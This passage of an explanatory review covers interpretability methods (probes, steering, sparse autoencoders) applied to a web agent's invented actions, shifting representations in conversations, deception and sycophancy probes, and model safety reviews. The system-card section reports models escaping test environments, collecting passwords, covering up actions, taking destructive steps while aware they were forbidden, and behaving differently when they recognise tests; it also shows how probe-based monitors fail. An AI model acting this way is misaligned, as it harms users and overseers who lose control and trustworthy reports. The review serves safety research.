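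The labels are part of the problem. The organisers call an answer robust if no kind of change lowers the model's accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, and spurious if any kind lowers it by at least 25. On the olympiad problems, the change that most often decided the label was a contradictory premise that leaves the problem without a solution (43% of cases, though from only seven problems). An entrant looking for brittle reasoning may therefore have been predicting whether a model checks the question for contradictions.

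To test whether Qwen3.5-4B uses the direction that their probe reads, Ishraq and colleagues steered the model along it at one layer and one strength. This shifted the probe's readings in later layers but did not change how long the model reasoned. As with the heads in the question-formation models, the signal was predictive but not shown to be causal. Stronger steering, or steering along more directions, might have had an effect.

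Finally, they tried the probe on MATH, a set of mostly easier competition problems that the organisers had labelled under an older rule. The probe's AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.35, so the harder problems here were more often robust. Much of the reversal may come from the labelling. A MATH problem's label usually depended on one change, moving the problem to a different subject, which the organisers had applied to 88% of the easiest problems but only 45% of the hardest. Among the 39 problems without that change, easy problems were again the robust ones, but the team chose this group only after seeing the reversal.

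## Internal methods in agents and in laboratory safety reviews

In each test of prediction so far, a network received one input and gave one answer. Developers also use language models as agents, which take many actions in sequence, such as clicking a link and then reading the page that opens. Each input depends on the agent's earlier actions, so the agent soon receives inputs that nobody wrote or tested in advance.

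### A web agent that invents search boxes

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, studied a common mistake that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, made in tasks on live websites. The model named page elements that weren't on its list of available actions. At each step, it received the task, a simplified description of the page, up to three of its previous steps, and this list. It had instructions, in capital letters, to choose only from the list. Over 300 episodes of at most ten steps each, it made this mistake in 32.6% of its 2,071 actions.

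One task was to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of CarMax, a car dealer. The model tried to type into a search box that wasn't on the page, when it could have clicked "Shop". Other invented elements had names such as "Explore" and "Find". The researchers also used the logit lens, which converts a layer's activations into the words they would produce if the model stopped there. In hallucinated actions, generic labels like these were already the top predictions between layers 21 and 27. The model seems to have produced actions that would suit a typical website, regardless of what was on the actual page.

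The researchers trained linear probes at each of the model's 28 layers to see how early the mistake was detectable. No episode contributed steps to both the training and the test data. At the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the best probe predicted hallucinated actions with an AUC of 0.80. Probes did much better at the point where the model begins to name a page element. They did well there even in the first layer, where little computation has taken place, so much of the signal probably came from the words the model had just written.

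They then steered the model along a probe's direction at layer 17, at the point where it begins to name the element. At the best strength, 85.4% of hallucinated actions became valid and 7.0% of valid actions became hallucinated. At the study's error rate, steering 1,000 actions would correct about 278 of the 326 hallucinated ones and introduce about 47 new ones, leaving about 95. But a valid action is only one that appears on the list, so it may not help with the task. For example, an agent looking for a Tesla might click a real link to the careers page. The percentages also suggest that this test used only about 41 hallucinated actions and 130 valid ones, so the true rates could be several points higher or lower.

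The researchers next presented the actions in the prompt as a numbered list instead of in JSON, a format that programs can read easily. They asked the model to reply in the numbered-list style too, and kept the tasks the same.

| Steering strength | Mistakes fixed, original format | Mistakes fixed, new format | Valid actions broken, original format | Valid actions broken, new format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
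| 10 | 43.9% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 20 | 75.6% | 41.9% | 3.1% | 2.3% |
| 40 | 85.4% | 58.1% | 7.0% | 7.0% |

The direction still fixed more than half of the mistakes, so it wasn't purely a response to JSON. But a change that most developers would consider cosmetic reduced its effect by about a third. Increasing the strength wouldn't obviously help, because in the original format a strength of 60 fixed only 48.8% of mistakes and broke 30.2% of valid actions. At 80, steering fixed no mistakes and broke nearly all valid actions.

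### Why the mistake is hard to locate

Aghzal and colleagues also looked for the components responsible for the hallucinations. Starting from valid actions, they amplified each MLP tenfold and added noise to each attention head, one at a time. Most of these changes had little effect. Some caused hallucinations, but not the kind in which the agent names a plausible element, such as a search box, that isn't there. Amplifying one MLP, for example, turned a valid element name into "VA R-1" followed by a string of zeros.

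They also tried more than 30 combinations of components. The best one tripled the output of every attention head in layer 22 and halved the MLPs in layers 22 to 24. It fixed 8.9% of the mistakes and broke 2.4% of the valid actions. Combining the ten heads with the largest individual effects fixed only about 4.5% of the mistakes.

Steering may have worked so much better because all the components write to the same residual stream. If forty of them each contribute a little to the choice of "Search", changing any one has almost no effect, while steering along a single direction can counteract their sum. But these experiments don't prove that the computation is spread out. Turning whole heads and MLPs up or down is crude, and backup components could hide the importance of individual ones, as they do in GPT-2 small.

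Finding the part of the prompt responsible was just as hard. Where the model had written "Search", adding noise to the action list lowered the probability of that word to 0.325, while adding noise to the task description left it at 0.672. So the list matters, but this doesn't show which property of the list leads the model to invent a search box. In a question about the Eiffel Tower, a researcher can replace the landmark with "Colosseum" and see whether the answer changes to Rome, but a list of page elements has no such obvious substitute.

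The source of the element's name also varied from step to step. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same element before, so the model could copy the name from its record of previous steps, and corrupting the action list didn't change its choice. A researcher who studied only those steps might conclude that the model doesn't use the list.

Explanations that cover several steps face a further problem. Let $\mathcal{E}_t$ be the state of the website at step $t$, $x_t$ what the model reads from it, $h_t$ the accumulated history and $a_t$ the action. Then

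$$h_t = u(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(h_t, x_t), \qquad \mathcal{E}_{t+1} = f(\mathcal{E}_t, a_t).$$

Here $u$ updates the history, $\pi$ is the model's choice and $f$ is the website's response. If the model clicks "Shop" in one run and "Help" in another, the next page, the next prompt, the history and every later action differ too. Activation patching needs two runs that differ in one controlled respect, but after a single click these runs differ in almost everything.

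The researchers still tried to build matched runs by deleting the model's chosen action from the list and running the model again. The model hallucinated in only 38% of these reruns, so the deletion often failed to produce the mistake they wanted to study. At the next step, the model chose the same action in the original run and the rerun 28% of the time, and the word overlap between the two runs' pages was 0.52, where 1 means identical.

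A researcher can still freeze the prompt from any one step and patch it like an ordinary prompt. That might explain why the model chose "Search" on that page, but not how the agent reached the page or whether an earlier step had already committed it to searching. Aghzal and colleagues tested only web navigation, but they expect the same difficulty with agents that write code, where an early misdiagnosis of a bug can shape all the later repairs.

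A sparse autoencoder didn't help here either. The researchers applied a public one with 131,072 features to the model's last layer and looked at the ten features that best separated hallucinated from valid actions. Most of these features made words unrelated to the mistake more likely. The researchers attribute this to the autoencoder's training data, which was text rather than agents' interactions with websites. Results from one autoencoder at one layer are weak evidence for that explanation, but it would be easy to check by training another on agents' records.

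### Directions that change during a conversation

An ordinary chat also builds up context, which alone can change what a direction in activation space indicates. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) studied the company's open model Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", supplied each possible answer in turn, and trained a linear probe to separate the factual answers from the false ones.

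When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two examples of wrong answers, their first probe began to score false answers as more factual than true ones. It had apparently learned to detect the answer the prompt called for, which is normally the true one. They therefore trained a second probe on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, so that only factuality would predict the label in both.

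They measured how well the probe separated the answers with

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\big],$$

where $\phi$ is the probe's score, $a_i^+$ the factual answer to question $q_i$, and $a_i^-$ the false one. If the factual answer scores 3 and the false one −2, that question adds 5. If a conversation changes the scores to −1 and 2, it adds −3.

The researchers then inserted conversations before the questions. In one, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In another, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The margin stayed positive throughout for general science questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic. The accuracy of the model's answers also fell, from 77.8% to 0% on questions about chakras but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

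The results were similar whether Gemma had written its side of the conversation or the researchers had supplied a script. When the script was a debate between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the representations flipped back and forth as the speaker changed. Science fiction stories had much weaker effects. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the representations follow the role the model is playing and should not be taken as evidence that its beliefs have changed.

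A monitor that interrupts a conversation when an answer falls on the "false" side of such a probe would therefore miss false claims about chakras precisely when the conversation had led the model to make them. Checking the probe on a few science questions midway wouldn't reveal the fault, because the probe would still classify those correctly. The effect was strongest in the largest Gemma 3 model tested, weaker in the 12-billion-parameter model, and slight in the 4-billion-parameter model.

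They also steered the model at different points in a conversation and found that the same intervention sometimes had opposite effects at two of those points. They steered before the model answered, whereas the probes were applied to the answer itself, so these experiments don't show that the factuality direction controls what the model says. The experiments used only a few conversations, chosen to be extreme, so they don't measure how often a probe would fail in everyday use. They do show that a probe that passes one test of robustness, such as opposite day, may fail another.

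### Safety probes on unfamiliar data

Bajwa and Poesio also tested their probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on unfamiliar data. For each test set, the table gives the AUC of the best of five kinds of probe. This slightly overstates how well the method would work in practice, because a developer would have to choose a probe in advance.

| What the probe detects | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
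| Deception | 1.000 | 0.992 where only the described situation makes an answer deceptive; 0.706 on role-play with honest and deceptive answers |
| High stakes | 0.996 | 0.774 on real conversations |
| Sycophancy | 0.976 | 0.879 on arithmetic |

The detector's measured performance depended heavily on the deception set. In the first set, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive examples contain exactly the same answer and differ only in the instructions or background information, whereas in the role-play set the answers themselves differ. A developer who tested only on the first set would have thought the detector almost perfect. Even the sycophancy probe's score fell by about 0.10 on the arithmetic examples, although they used the same template as its training data.

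Bajwa and Poesio suspect their model's size is to blame, since other researchers reported an AUC of 0.964 on the same role-play set with a 70-billion-parameter model. Size may be part of the cause, but in one direct comparison they cite, the same high-stakes probe scored 0.887 on an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.916 on a 70-billion-parameter one, a much smaller difference.

Their steering experiments separate two effects that are easy to confuse. For the first, they showed the model a harmless transcript, steered it while it read, and asked whether the behaviour was present. If $D$ is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", the effect is

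$$\frac{D_{\text{steered}} - D_{\text{absent}}}{D_{\text{present}} - D_{\text{absent}}},$$

where "absent" and "present" refer to ordinary transcripts without and with the behaviour. A value of 1 means that steering changed the model's judgement as much as the real behaviour would. For the second effect, they let the steered model write a reply, and another language model rated the reply from 1 to 10 for the behaviour.

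With the high-stakes direction on real conversations, the first effect, on the model's judgement, reached 1.34, so the model judged harmless conversations to be high-stakes more readily than real high-stakes ones. Yet the rating of its replies rose only from 1.67 to 2.38. On the arithmetic questions, one sycophancy direction raised the sycophancy rating from about 1 to 9.42, but it moved the model's judgement the wrong way and made its replies much less coherent. Each rating averages only 24 replies, and nobody checked the rater against human ratings. Still, a researcher who reports that steering "increased sycophancy" should say which of the two effects they measured.

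### What internal evidence adds to a system card

Developers often release a model with a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic has used internal methods in several of these safety reviews, mostly to interpret behaviour that other tests had already found.

Anthropic described its use of such methods on Claude Opus 4.6 as experimental. It used attribution graphs, sparse autoencoder features, and activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. The company used more of this evidence in its review of Claude Mythos Preview, which it called its most capable model when it published the system card in April 2026. *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of that part of the card, describes an autoencoder trained on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the network. Researchers used gradients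 to find the features that most affected the output, which had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion".

The same review also included about 2,300 behavioural test sessions, scored on some 30 measures, according to *Overview*, another summary of the card. Early versions of the model had escaped from test environments, collected passwords and covered up what they had done. *Section 4a*, a summary of the alignment assessment, reports that features for rule-breaking and concealment were regularly active during such actions, even when the model's written reasoning showed no sign of either. A reviewer who had read only the reasoning might have attributed some of these incidents to confusion.

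Anthropic drew a similar conclusion about the later Claude Mythos 5, which sometimes still took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Analyses of the model's internals indicated that it was "aware that these actions are transgressive" when it took them. The remedy depends on whether a model recognises that an action is forbidden. If it deletes a database because it doesn't recognise this, its developers can teach it the rule, but if it represents the rule and breaks it anyway, more examples may not help.

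How far this evidence can be trusted depends on whether the features are labelled correctly. A feature called "concealment" might be active because the model is planning to hide something, or because the files it is reading discuss hiding things. A label based on typical examples can be wrong in new contexts, which agents often encounter. For example, Ronge and colleagues' coffee feature also responded to coffins. Selecting features by their effect on the output helps, since it rules out those that are active without affecting the output, but it doesn't test whether the labels are correct.

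Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this had so far had only modest effects on its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the later system card for Mythos 5.2 for leaving unclear how common such recognition was in the audit, and for giving little or no estimate of how it changes the model's behaviour. Without knowing the size and direction of that effect, readers can't correct a safety score for it.

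Interventions can help show whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test. Barez and colleagues describe how Anthropic's researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 so that signs of being tested had less influence on its behaviour, then examined how it behaved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for that model also covers stress tests in unusual and extreme situations, so steering supplemented an ordinary behavioural review. In a similar experiment on Opus 4.6, which thezvi discusses in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse. The experiment alone doesn't show why. The ordinary tests may have made the model look slightly safer than it is, or noticing something artificial about a request may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the steering disabled a safeguard that would also work in real use.

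The overall verdicts still seem to depend more on behaviour than on internal evidence. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It cited increased uncertainty after models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) separates misalignment that pervades everything a model does from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. The company considers it very unlikely that its models have severe pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. For context-dependent misalignment, it claims only that the expected harm is low. The report's stated limitations include that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their capabilities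 and tendencies may change suddenly with scale. Context-dependent misalignment is also the harder case for internal methods, since a feature active only in a rare situation won't show up until someone creates that situation.

### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Researchers disagree about whether to accept tools that work without a full explanation. In 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for what they called pragmatic interpretability. As Barez and colleagues summarise it, researchers should choose tasks on today's models that stand in for problems expected in future ones, measure their progress on those tasks, and use whatever works, even if it doesn't involve looking inside the model. The group had already given sparse autoencoders a lower priority after a simple probe beat them at detecting harmful prompts.

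One such task is an auditing game, in which researchers train a model to pursue a hidden goal, then ask teams who don't know the goal to find it using different methods. Because the researchers know the goal, they can check the teams' answers and see which methods help an auditor. But a planted goal may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by itself.

Defenders of what Barez and colleagues call ambitious interpretability think this approach gives up too much. Leo Gao, who argued for ambitious interpretability in 2025, wants to reverse-engineer models until researchers have a theory that predicts how the models behave. In this view, partial understanding can't rule out hidden failures, because the unexplained part might contain them. Gao concedes that current tools fall far short of this goal. He proposes starting with lenient measures of how faithful an explanation is and moving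 to stricter ones as methods improve.

Pragmatists and ambitious researchers can both cite the web-agent study. Pragmatists can say that steering removed most of the mistakes even though nobody knew why the model made them. Ambitious researchers can reply that, because nobody knew why, nobody could predict that a numbered list would weaken the steering. Pragmatists could respond that developers should test each format before using it, which is sensible for changes they make deliberately. Such testing helps less when a conversation drifts towards chakras, or when someone is looking for a format that the developer didn't test.

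Barez and colleagues rate the ambitious approach as highly robust to deception by a model and the pragmatic approach as moderately robust. They also rate the ambitious approach as hard to scale and slow to produce benefits, and note that most of its results come from small, controlled settings. The high robustness rating therefore describes what a complete explanation would offer if someone produced one. A company that plans to release a model next month has only partial methods to choose from.

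A third group, including Zou and colleagues, would study whole representations inside the network rather than small components. One direction corrected 85% of the agent's mistakes, while the best set of heads and MLPs corrected 9%, which is probably the strongest practical argument for this approach. A direction may be the right size of unit, but Lampinen and colleagues' results suggest that its interpretation may need to change with the context.

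In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) propose relying mainly on a system's behaviour. They want qualified experts to certify a system by checking its outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes. They distinguish trust, which rests on feeling that one understands a system, from reliance, which rests on its record of performance, and think that people need only reliance. They criticise explanations offered to users after the fact, often by a simpler model such as the one LIME fits. Because they accept technical analysis of a model's internals, they object less to ablation or patching than their title suggests.

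A system's performance record covers only the situations in which it was observed, as the models that wrote insecure code in 2024 showed. Some behavioural safeguards also have weaknesses. Barez and colleagues point out that a filter on a model's inputs and outputs leaves the model itself unchanged, so anyone who downloads an open model can remove the filter. Written safety instructions often work better than steering, but models tend to follow them less well as conversations grow longer. Barez and colleagues conclude that internal and behavioural methods complement each other.

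Some researchers are trying to build networks that are easier to understand, so that they don't have to choose between a useful tool and a full explanation. They train a model so that few of its weights or features are active, or change its components so that each does something simpler. It is unclear whether these methods can eventually make complete explanations practical.
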